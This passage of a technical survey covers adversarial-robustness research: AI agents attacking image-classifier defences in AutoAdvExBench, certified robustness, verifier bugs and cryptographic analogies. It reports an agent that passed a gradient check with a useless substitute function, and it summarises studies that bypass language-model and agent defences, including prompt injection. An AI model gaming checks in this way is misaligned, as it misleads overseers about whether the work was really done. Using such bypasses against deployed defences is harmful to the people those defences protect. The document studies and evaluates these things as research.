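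The other weakness is that defences can change during a dispute. Designers should be free to repair their work, but an attacker who needs two days to attack a defence may then spend weeks asking for the next version, and the designers can always say that a better one is coming. Meanwhile, the published claim stays in the record. The MNIST challenge avoided this in 2017 because its organisers froze the model and published its hash before anyone attacked it. Conferences could ask designers to do the same when they submit a defence paper. A repaired defence would then be a new claim with its own evaluation, and the result of the attack on the old version would stand.

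## Defences attacked by AI agents and by contestants

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs and use the results to choose its next step. For a few dollars, an agent might do the two days of work that a specialist needs to attack a defence. If agents were good enough, a conference could use them to attack every defence before accepting the paper. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how close agents were to that. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of a set of teaching exercises, but only 37% of the defences in code that researchers had written for their own papers.

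### Collecting defences that still run

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe the collection in an earlier version of the paper. They began with 612,495 papers, almost everything posted to a large preprint server over ten years. A simple statistical classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose a defence. The researchers then dropped papers without a link to code, sorted the rest by hand, and kept 211 that certainly proposed a defence and were not near-copies of each other. For example, they kept only a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, since an attack on one usually works on the others.

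The code for most of the 211 papers did not run, even after a few hours of work on each. It relied on outdated software libraries, or lacked instructions for installing it or training the model. The researchers got the code for 46 papers working. This gave 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and other people had rewritten some of the code. These include thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all, three versions of Sabre and *Ensemble everything everywhere*.

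Experts selected defences with public code but could run only 22% of them. The difficulty of running published code limits cheap re-attacks more than the price of an agent does.

The other 24 defences come from a self-study course that Carlini and Alex Kurakin wrote in 2020. They are also from the literature, but their code was rewritten to be as short and clear as possible. Comparing the two sets therefore gives a rough idea of how much of the difficulty of an attack comes from the code and how much from the defence itself.

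### What the agent receives and what counts as a break

The agent may receive the paper, the defence's source code, a correct program for running the defended model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return 1,000 altered images within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It can use any method, with no limit on time or attempts. As in the MNIST challenge, a checker needs only the images to measure the changes and count how many the model labels correctly.

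Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its clean accuracy. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, the threshold is 45%. This rule makes counting easy but does not take into account the robust accuracy the designers claimed. If they had claimed 70% for this model, an attack that reduced its accuracy to 46% would refute the claim but not count as a break.

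None of three models broke a defence when given the paper and the code and asked for a complete attack in one go, even in eight attempts. When the models could run their programs and correct the errors up to 30 times, the best one broke three defences. General-purpose coding agents did little better. The researchers therefore built an agent that follows the steps a specialist would take.

1. Write a function that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a probability for every label.
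2. Make the function differentiable, using BPDA if the defence contains a step such as rounding.
3. Take one step with the fast gradient sign method, to check that the gradient leads towards misclassified images.
4. Extend the single step to a full PGD attack and return the images.

Specialists thus supplied the plan, and the agent had to carry it out on unfamiliar code.

### Exercises and research code

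| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The figures for Sonnet 3.7 come from the earlier version of the paper. That version also gives the count for Sonnet 3.5 on research code as six of 51 in one place and nine in another, so the 13% is approximate.

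The exercises are a poor guide to performance on research code. Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research defences. Sonnet 3.7 did worse than Sonnet 3.5 on the exercises but better on the research code.

Some of the research defences are robust, which explains part of the gap separately from messy code. The lowest accuracy any agent reached on a TRADES network was 57.2%. The best known attack on the leaderboard's TRADES network leaves 53.1%, still well over half of its clean accuracy, so even a perfect attacker would probably be scored as failing here. At least six more of the 51 defences are adversarially trained networks that kept between 60% and 66% accuracy under the agents' best attacks. Leaving out all seven raises the ensemble's success rate from 37% to only about 43%, so most of the gap remains.

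### Where the attacks stopped

Carlini and colleagues published the agents' logs on a website, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*. For each stage, they counted the research defences, out of 51, on which each agent succeeded.

| Stage completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working function | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
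| Usable gradient | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Sonnet 3.7 failed on 40 defences. In 20 of those cases it never produced a working function, so it never attacked the defence at all. It lost nine more at the gradient stage, nine at the single step and two at PGD. (Judging success in the middle stages is partly subjective, as Carlini and colleagues point out.)

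Most failures at the first stage were programming problems. Many defences alter the image with complicated code in ordinary Python, which the agent could not convert into the array operations needed to compute gradients. For some randomised defences, the agent wrote a correct function but failed to identify it as correct because the outputs never matched exactly. Old software caused problems throughout, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks.

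The later failures had more to do with the defences. At the second stage, the agent usually met a step with no usable gradient and no obvious smooth substitute. In one case it passed the check by writing its own gradient function, which returned the sum of the pixel values. The result was nonzero but useless for finding adversarial examples. When PGD failed because the gradient was masked, the agent never found the right repair, although the standard ones dated from 2018.

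Giving the agent the paper that described the defence sometimes worsened its results, and adding a published attack on that defence did not significantly improve them. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents did not succeed by remembering published attacks from their training data. That inference is reasonable for agents that mostly got stuck on the code, but it would be less convincing for a stronger agent, which could use what it remembered. A fair test of newer models therefore needs defences that nobody has attacked in print.

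### Agents and specialists on the same defences

The earlier version of the paper also lists the results for each defence, many of which specialists had attacked. The specialists' results can be compared only roughly with the paper's, because the networks and test images sometimes differ. The comparison also assumes that the benchmark's numbering of the Sabre versions follows the order of release.

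| Defence | Clean accuracy in the benchmark | Lowest accuracy by any agent | Lowest accuracy by specialists or a standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0.16% |
| Sabre, first version | 99.8% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Sabre, second version | 99.4% | 99.2% | Below the baseline |
| Sabre, third version | 87.9% | 18.6% | 0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | Under 5% |
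| Neural differential equation | 94.4% | 90.9% | 64.2% |
| *Ensemble everything everywhere* | 85.2% | 83.7% | 10.9% |

An agent came within about four points of the best known result on TRADES, where attacks using ordinary gradients work. The agents had almost no success against *Ensemble everything everywhere*, and none found the one-line change that broke the second version of Sabre.

Results also varied widely between agents. Sonnet 3.7 reduced the first version of Sabre to 3.1%, but the same model with extended reasoning left it at 98.9%. Sonnet 3.5 reduced k-winners-take-all to 2.0% on its own, but only to 58.4% when o3-mini gave it advice after every five actions. Because of this variation, an ensemble does better than its best member.

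### Cost, and the missing results for 2026

Model fees in early 2025 ranged from $0.51 per defence with Sonnet 3.5 to $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. Attacking all 75 defences with o1 cost about $280, plus the use of a computer with one graphics processor. A conference could afford to run several agents on each submission at these prices.

All these success rates are for models from 2025 or earlier. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an AutoAdvExBench result for a 2026 model, and the website with the logs lists nothing newer than Sonnet 3.7. Agents can probably do much better than the 37% now, because the agents of 2025 failed largely at ordinary programming, a skill that was improving fast. Carlini and colleagues note that accuracy on one test of repairing real software had risen from 4% to 55% in less than a year.

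The closest evidence from 2026 concerns attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents, working without human help, devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. It recommends this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defence. The result shows that agents can improve on specialists' methods when the target is already running and the score is clear, but not how well they would cope with an old, badly documented image defence.

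### Defences for language models

Defences for language models are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers or outsiders from taking control of an AI agent. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most. In an online contest with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none.

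On a selected group of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%. The comparison favours the contestants, since it counts a scenario as a success if any one of them succeeded, but it is still a reason not to rely on automated attacks alone. With images, however, simple programs find adversarial examples far better than people can, partly because brightness, unlike text, varies smoothly.

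*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences for AI agents and found that fixed tests often overstated the protection. Some system-level defences, which restrict what an agent may do, still protected the agents. The most effective one also reduced the agents' usefulness the most on four of the five models, while two others reduced it by at most seven percentage points. The attackers had only a few attempts and could see only whether each one worked, so the defences have not yet passed the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues recommend.

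### How to read an agent's success or failure

When an AI agent breaks a defended model, the result is as conclusive for that model as if a person had produced the altered images. The break refutes the published defence only if the agent attacked a faithful implementation of it. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so a break in their benchmark does not conclusively show that the published method fails.

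An agent's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence than a success. An agent that could not load the code never tested the defence, and roughly this happened in half of Sonnet 3.7's failures on research code. Even a completed attack may be weak. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, reports that AutoDojo barely improved on the original attacks in one setting. It leaves this result out of its stress tests because the attack put too little pressure on the defence, although many designers would have reported it as a success.

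A large number of attacks is not much reassurance either, because it is a poor guide to how many different weaknesses a tester has tried. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on a study in which automated tools produced thousands of successful attacks on AI agents, many of them variations on a few tricks. In three of four tests, models retrained on the larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack than models retrained on the smaller one. The tests were small, with 40 tasks in the one reported in detail.

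When an agent fails to break a defence, a conference could learn more by checking where the agent stopped. If the agent never had a working gradient, the defence remains untested. If its attack finished, reviewers could apply the usual checks for a weak attack. Specialists could then spend their two days on the defences that the agents had attacked competently but failed to break.

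## Guarantees by mathematical proof

Even if every specialist and every AI agent fails to break a defence, a better attack may still exist. A certificate rules out such an attack on a particular input by proving that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best known attack.

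Computer scientists have also proved that in some artificial tasks a robust classifier exists but learning it would take too much computing time, and that in others adversarial examples exist but an attacker's computer would take too long to find them.

### Bounding the network layer by layer

Researchers call a program that searches for certificates a verifier. For an image x with true label y, it has to show that

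min over allowed x′ of [ min_{i≠y} ( z(x′)_y − z(x′)ᵢ ) ] > 0,

where z(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for label i. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that finding this minimum exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means that every known exact method can take exponentially long. Many verifiers therefore compute a number that is certain not to exceed the minimum. If that number is above zero, the certificate is complete. If it is below zero, the image may or may not be robust.

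Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to get such a number. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates, layer by layer, the range of every neuron's output. On the linear dog-and-truck classifier, the result is exact. With a budget of 4/255, the score of 1 can fall by at most 0.96, so the label is certain to stay "dog". With 8/255, no certificate is possible because an attack can change the label.

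In deeper networks the ranges become too wide, because IBP does not account for many neurons depending on the same pixels. Suppose a pixel value x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one neuron outputs x, and another outputs 1 − x. A third neuron adds the two, so its output is always 1. IBP computes a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for each of the first two neurons, and therefore a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for their sum. If the right label required a sum above 0.9, the image would be robust, but IBP could not prove it. Better verifiers track how neurons depend on each other. Where the bounds are still too loose, they split the problem into cases, such as a given neuron being on or off, and try to prove each case separately.

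Designers can also train a network to be easy to certify. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points that PGD finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. IBP training lowers the loss computed from the widened ranges, which is an upper bound. Pure training on upper bounds gives networks that verifiers can handle but that are less accurate on clean images, while adversarially trained networks are more accurate but hard to certify. Oddly, training on tighter bounds than IBP's gives worse results, apparently because the tighter loss is harder to optimise. The best recent methods combine an attack with IBP. Melis and colleagues minimise

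(1 − α) · KL( t(x) ‖ s(x_adv) ) + α · L_IBP,

where t(x) is the set of probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the clean image, s(x_adv) is the new network's output for an image altered by PGD, L_IBP is the loss computed from the ranges, and α sets the balance. This mixture is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. That does no harm to the certificates, because a verifier computes them after training and does not rely on how the training went.

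### One network measured from both sides

One model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, a five-layer network from 2020, has a proved lower bound on its robust accuracy, which can be compared directly with its measured accuracy under attack. The perturbation budget is the usual 8/255.

| Measure | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 44.73% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 32.64% |
| Certified accuracy | 32.24% |

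The two robust figures differ by 0.40 points, or 40 images out of 10,000. If the verifier's calculations are right, no future attack can reduce this network's accuracy below 32.24%. The table gives no proved figure for the record model, which has 73.71% accuracy under attack.

The certified network gives up much of its accuracy for the guarantee. It misclassifies more than half of all unaltered images, and its accuracy on them is about the same as that of the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues under attack (44.04%). The record model is still the better choice, because a new attack would have to more than halve its robust accuracy before the certified network did better. No attack on an ordinary adversarially trained network has caused nearly that large a drop in years.

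The entry is also old. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at this budget come from networks with a different kind of bound.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A network has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K · d. A two-class network's score f(x) therefore cannot cross zero when the input moves less than |f(x)|/K, and that distance is the certificate. For the dog-and-truck classifier under L2 distance, K is the L2 length of the weight vector, 0.02 × √3,072 ≈ 1.11. The picture with a score of 1 is therefore safe against any change with an L2 length below 0.90.

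Multiplying the constants of all the layers in a deep network gives a valid but usually very loose K. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a K of about 3,300, which shrinks the certified distance almost to nothing. Designers avoid this by building networks from layers that preserve distances exactly, so every constant is 1. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that computing such a network's answer once is enough to certify it, without a separate verifier.

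The restriction makes it harder for the network to learn. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that earlier networks of this type often failed to fit even small datasets, and that most had no more than 32 million weights. Its design scales to between one and two billion weights and raises certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to eight percentage points at an L2 distance of 1.

### Randomised smoothing

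Layer-by-layer bounds get harder to compute as networks grow, and Lipschitz networks need special layers. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems because it uses only the network's outputs. Others had proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees for it before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

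Take any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the input many times, lets f label each noisy copy, and outputs the most common label:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ),

where η is Gaussian noise, an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ for every brightness value. Let p be the probability of the winning label. If p is above one half, g gives the same label to every input within an L2 distance of

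R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The formula assumes that all the other votes go to a single class. If the runner-up's probability is at most q, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is larger when the other votes are split among several classes.

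The proof considers the worst f that could have produced the observed p.

1. An attacker who adds a change δ to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. The old and new clouds overlap if δ is short compared with the spread of the noise. In the overlap, f labels a noisy copy in the same way whichever cloud it came from.
3. The attacker does best if the copies labelled "dog" all lie on the side that the cloud is leaving. The worst f therefore has a flat border at right angles to δ, at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original picture.
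4. The change brings the centre of the cloud closer to that border by ‖δ‖, so "dog" still gets at least Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ) of the votes.
5. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The proof holds whatever the internal structure of f. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. Someone could build the worst-case f in step 3, so σ and p alone are not enough to prove a larger radius.

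For a linear classifier, the radius equals the true distance to the border. With σ = 0.5, the noise typically moves the dog-and-truck score by 0.5 × 1.11 ≈ 0.55. A picture with a score of 1 then gets the label "dog" on about 96.4% of noisy copies, which gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.80 = 0.90.

### From an L2 radius to an L-infinity budget

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 99% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture "dog". The certified radius is

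R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

After a change of length 0.5, "dog" still has at least 91% of the votes. After a change of length 1, it has at least 63%, and the guarantee ends at length 1.16. The noise is typically about 24 times that length (0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7), but its direction is random.

The guarantee looks weaker when the attacker has an L-infinity budget. Changing all 3,072 values by ε produces a change with an L2 length of ε × √3,072, so a radius of 1.16 covers only

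ε = 1.16 / 55.4 ≈ 0.021, or about 5.4/255.

The radius would have to be 1.74 to cover the usual budget of 8/255, and f would have to label about 99.975% of the noisy copies correctly. A given radius covers a smaller budget on larger pictures. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the radius of 1.16 covers less than 1/255. Cohen and colleagues reply that larger pictures remain recognisable under stronger noise, so σ and the radius can grow with the resolution.

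### Sampling error and cost

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it.

1. Label 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Label 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Compute from the count a lower limit for p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, output the label and the radius that follows from the limit. Otherwise abstain.

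Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so up to ten in 10,000 could be expected to be false. Using the lower limit instead of the observed share also reduces the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, if 9,900 of 10,000 copies are labelled "dog", the radius is about 1.11 instead of 1.16. Even if all 10,000 agree, it cannot exceed 1.60, so this set-up cannot certify a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the maximum rises to 1.91.

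Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on one graphics card to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture, so the full CIFAR-10 test set would take almost 42 hours. Recent work uses fewer noisy copies of each picture but larger networks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) labels 10,000 copies. For ImageNet, each copy passes through a diffusion model with 552 million weights, which removes the noise, and then a classifier with 305 million. DiffPure has much the same components but lacks the large vote under a known kind of noise that the theorem requires.

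A user who wants only the label can get it from 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture. But with so few copies, the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker can raise that rate by finding changes within the certified radius that make the vote almost even. The certificate guarantees that no wrong label wins the full vote, but it doesn't prevent abstention, so it is little help to a system that has to answer every time.

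### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifiers had certified accuracies of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Adding more noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image, and the classifier used for a radius of 3 had a clean accuracy of only 44%.

The table gives more recent results. The MNIST figure comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), and the others from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), which reports clean accuracies of up to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on ImageNet. The last column converts each radius as above.

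| Data | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | L-infinity budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 | 92.0% | 11.4/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 44.3% | 3.5/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 12.5% | 9.2/255 |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 32.7% | 1.0/255 |

Smoothing works poorly against L-infinity attacks. The smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier is certified on 12.5% of images at a radius of 2.0, slightly more than a budget of 8/255 requires, while the small network from 2020 is certified on 32.24% at 8/255. On MNIST, a radius of 1.25 covers a budget of about 0.045, far below the 0.3 usual for attacks on that dataset.

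*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports the best certified accuracy among the methods it compares, but its ImageNet result of 32.7% at a radius of 1.5 may not be a record. The paper lists an older combination of smoothing and adversarial training with 45% at a radius of 1.0 and 28% at 2.0. The older method's accuracy at 1.5 must lie between those figures, so it could be higher than 32.7%. The paper also finds that methods with diffusion models do better still on ImageNet, though its own method runs 9 to 12 times faster.

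Disputes over certified accuracy are milder than those over attacks. A designer can measure it without being good at breaking the model, and a rival's new attack cannot reduce the figure. The figure can still be wrong if the program that computed it has a bug.

### Bugs in the software that checks proofs

At VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, several programs try to prove or refute the same statements about neural networks. In 2023 one program, Marabou, reported proofs for every statement in a set about vision transformers. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an outside program that Marabou used, although no competitor had been able to find a counterexample to any of the statements. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, cite this case to explain why they built a set of false statements on which to test verifiers.

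They trained 26 small networks with planted counterexamples. For each chosen input, they picked a random point near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. They also trained the network adversarially on everything else, using the attacks from the last 300 rounds of training so that fixing one weak spot did not reopen another. They kept only the counterexamples that AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts failed to find. This left 206 robustness statements known to be false, so a verifier that reports a proof of any of them has a bug.

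| Verifier | False proofs, out of 206 |
|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| α,β-CROWN | 10 |
| NeuralSAT | 10 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 |

(The counts for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for the worse of two settings. The last two programs in the table could not process the transformers, which produced 19 of the 29 errors of the older Marabou.)

The ten false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT have the same cause. Both programs use a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that two settings of average pooling, a common type of layer, were always equal. When they differed, the library gave wrong bounds without any warning. Comparing the two verifiers would not have revealed the error, because their results agreed. The library's developers have since corrected the error. Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors, but its developers suspect its use of a commercial optimisation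 program.

The tools' errors affected only five of the 26 networks. Very thorough attacks also missed 206 adversarial examples, even though these networks take only 10 to 75 input values, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10. This shows that a strong standard attack can fail completely on a tiny model, but not how common such cases are in ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues had hidden the examples on purpose.

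The competition adopted the benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed it, even though its own program had failed the test. A competitor now loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. But the judges usually don't know the right answer, so they can penalise a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample.

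Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds every result, so a certificate for an image very close to the decision boundary may fail on a real computer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the judges used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one program could prove a statement, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, an altered input has to respect the limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but can't be used to penalise a competitor's proof.

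### A robust classifier that nobody can learn

All these methods certify already trained networks. They do not show whether anyone can train a highly robust one. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why nobody had: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm.

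One argument is that a shortage of data doesn't explain why robust classifiers are hard to learn. If at least one of M candidate classifiers is robust, a learner can pick out a good one with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of M. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, that means some multiple of 1,000 examples. But the learner would have to test every candidate, which no computer could do.

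To show that computation can be the obstacle, they built a task with two classes of points in a high-dimensional space. Along a few secret directions, the two classes cluster in different places. The clusters are arranged so that their simple averages match those of pure noise, and the points are pure noise in every other direction. Anyone who knows the secret directions can separate the classes robustly. An algorithm that uses only averages over the data needs exponentially many of them, even if they are extremely precise. Most common training methods, including gradient descent, work this way.

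That left open whether a different type of algorithm could succeed. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covered every fast algorithm by relying on a standard assumption from cryptography.

1. Choose two large prime numbers p and q in secret, each with remainder 3 when divided by 4, and multiply them to get N.
2. For the class "random", draw a string of random bits.
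3. For the class "generated", draw a random seed and turn it into a number x₀ that is a square modulo N (counting only remainders after division by N). Take the square root modulo N, then the square root of the result, and so on. Write down the seed, followed by a 1 for every odd root and a 0 for every even one.
4. Add one more value to each string that gives away its class.

With p = 7 and q = 11, N is 77. Each number has several square roots, and the rule is to take the one that is itself a square. Starting from 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and then 4 again (9² is 81, which leaves 4 when divided by 77). The bits are 1, 1, 0, 0. The calculation is easy for someone who knows 7 and 11, but if the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer without knowing the primes.

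An ordinary learner reads the extra value from step 4 and classifies everything correctly. An attacker can change that value with a tiny perturbation, and then only the bits separate the classes. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that no fast algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain similar-looking numbers without knowing p and q. If it holds, no fast learner can find a classifier that does much better than guessing once the attacker has acted. But a fast, robust classifier does exist. It uses p and q to regenerate the bits from the seed and compares them with the string. A generated string matches, while a random one agrees in about half of the places.

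Bubeck, Lee and colleagues state that such a classifier tolerates changes almost as large as the inputs. A follow-up, *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), states that the efficient classifier corrects only a fixed number of altered bits. The seed is probably the reason, because if an attacker flips some of its bits, the regenerated string is entirely different and the classifier has to guess which bits changed. An error-correcting code, which stores information with enough redundancy to repair a limited number of changes, should solve this. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020), Döttling, Grosse and colleagues describe the general recipe with such a code. It takes a task that no fast algorithm can learn, protects the inputs with the code, and appends the label as one unprotected bit.

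### Attackers with limited computing power

Limits on computation hurt the defender in these tasks, but they can also hurt the attacker, as they do in cryptography. Certificates don't account for this, because they rule out even adversarial examples that no real attacker could find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) gives the first task in which an attacker's limited computing power provably protects a classifier.

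The construction uses digital signatures. A signing key produces a short signature for a message, and a matching verification key lets anyone check it. Without the signing key, it is infeasible to produce a valid signature for a new message. The construction starts from any classifier h that is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

1. For each example x, create a new pair of keys.
2. Sign x with the signing key, and leave that key out of the example.
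3. Protect the verification key with an error-correcting code.
4. Combine x, the signature and the encoded key into the new example. Its label is the label of x.
5. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier outputs h(x). If not, it outputs a special symbol that means "tampered".

An attacker who alters only the signature achieves nothing, because h(x) stays the same. One who alters x needs a valid signature for the new version but cannot make one. The remaining option is to substitute a verification key whose signing key the attacker has, but the code repairs the key unless the attacker changes more of the input than the budget allows. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature. The signature is short, so replacing it uses little of the budget, and the classifier becomes about as vulnerable as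 h.

The proof requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and short signatures require especially hard ones. Conversely, Garg and colleagues proved that if examples are easy to generate and attackers with unlimited computing power do noticeably better than those with limited power, some problems must have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, even in typical cases. This type of defence therefore needs an assumption like those cryptographers make.

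Here the attacker can change only a limited number of positions in the input, but can change each by any amount. The first construction also counts the output "tampered" as a success for the defender, but a car that has to read a road sign needs to know what the sign says. A second version always outputs a label and repeats the signature many times so that the attacker cannot change all the copies. It works only for a specially designed task, whereas the first can be built around any existing classifier.

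### Why photographs are a different case

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call natural data the most important open question for their thesis. A proof about photographs would need a mathematical description of which pictures occur and how often, and there is no agreed description. Photographs are also easier than the artificial tasks, since adversarially trained networks do far better than guessing on CIFAR-10 under attack, while no fast learner does much better than guessing on the artificial tasks. Computational limits could still explain the remaining gap to human performance, but nobody has proved that they do.

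The signature construction fails on photographs because they arrive without signatures. A camera could sign its files, but compressing or resizing a picture would then invalidate the signature just as an attack would, and if someone put a sticker on a road sign, the camera would correctly sign its photograph of the altered sign. The signature also leaves h as easy to fool as before. Garg and colleagues leave open whether limits on computing power can protect an image classifier in some other way.

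Both sets of results, like every certificate, also assume that everyone knows in advance how to measure a change. Döttling and colleagues object that for pictures no single distance covers exactly the changes that people fail to notice. They construct a task to show that this uncertainty can matter. In simplified form, each example contains three copies of its label, each encrypted with its own very long key. A model with room for only one key can be robust if its designer knows which two copies the attacker cannot touch, because it can store the key to one of them. If the attacker waits until after training to choose a copy to replace, they can replace the one that the model can read. Only a model large enough to hold all three keys is safe, because it can take a majority vote.

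## How far the norms of cryptography apply

Cryptographers seldom have an absolute proof that a cipher is secure, yet banks and governments trust ciphers because of the practices cryptographers follow. Researchers who test image classifiers have adopted one of these practices, Kerckhoffs's principle, and some designers of defences have tried to adopt more.

### How a cipher earns trust

In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to design the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher for general use. Each team had to publish its design in full, so that only the key would be secret. NIST accepted fifteen candidates in 1998 and asked the public to attack them. The rival teams had good reason to try, and soon found weaknesses in several designs. A team that included David Wagner, who later co-wrote two of the re-attack studies with Carlini, broke a candidate called FROG. NIST cut the list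 to five in 1999 and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

Cryptographers also measure how far a cipher is from failing. AES with a 128-bit key repeats much the same scrambling step for ten rounds, and cryptographers test attacks on versions with fewer rounds. When NIST chose AES, the best attacks worked on versions with six or seven rounds. In 2011 Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published an attack on all ten. It takes about 2^126.1 steps, while trying every key takes 2^128, so it is almost four times faster but still far beyond any computer.

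Some encryption systems come with a reduction, a proof that anyone who broke the system could solve a well-studied mathematical problem. Breaking Rabin's system of 1979, for example, is as hard as factoring large numbers. AES has no such proof. Cryptographers trust it because attacks on it have failed and because its designers argued that the known kinds of attack cannot work.

SIKE shows that this process can miss a fatal weakness for years. It was a candidate in a later NIST competition, for encryption that quantum computers cannot break, and it used an idea that Jao and De Feo had published in 2011. Everything about SIKE was public, and specialists had examined the idea behind it for eleven years when NIST kept it for a fourth round of study in July 2022. Later that month, Castryck and Decru published an attack that used a theorem from 1997 to recover a key for the smallest version in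 about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard, however, and finding weaknesses before that step is the purpose of such a competition.

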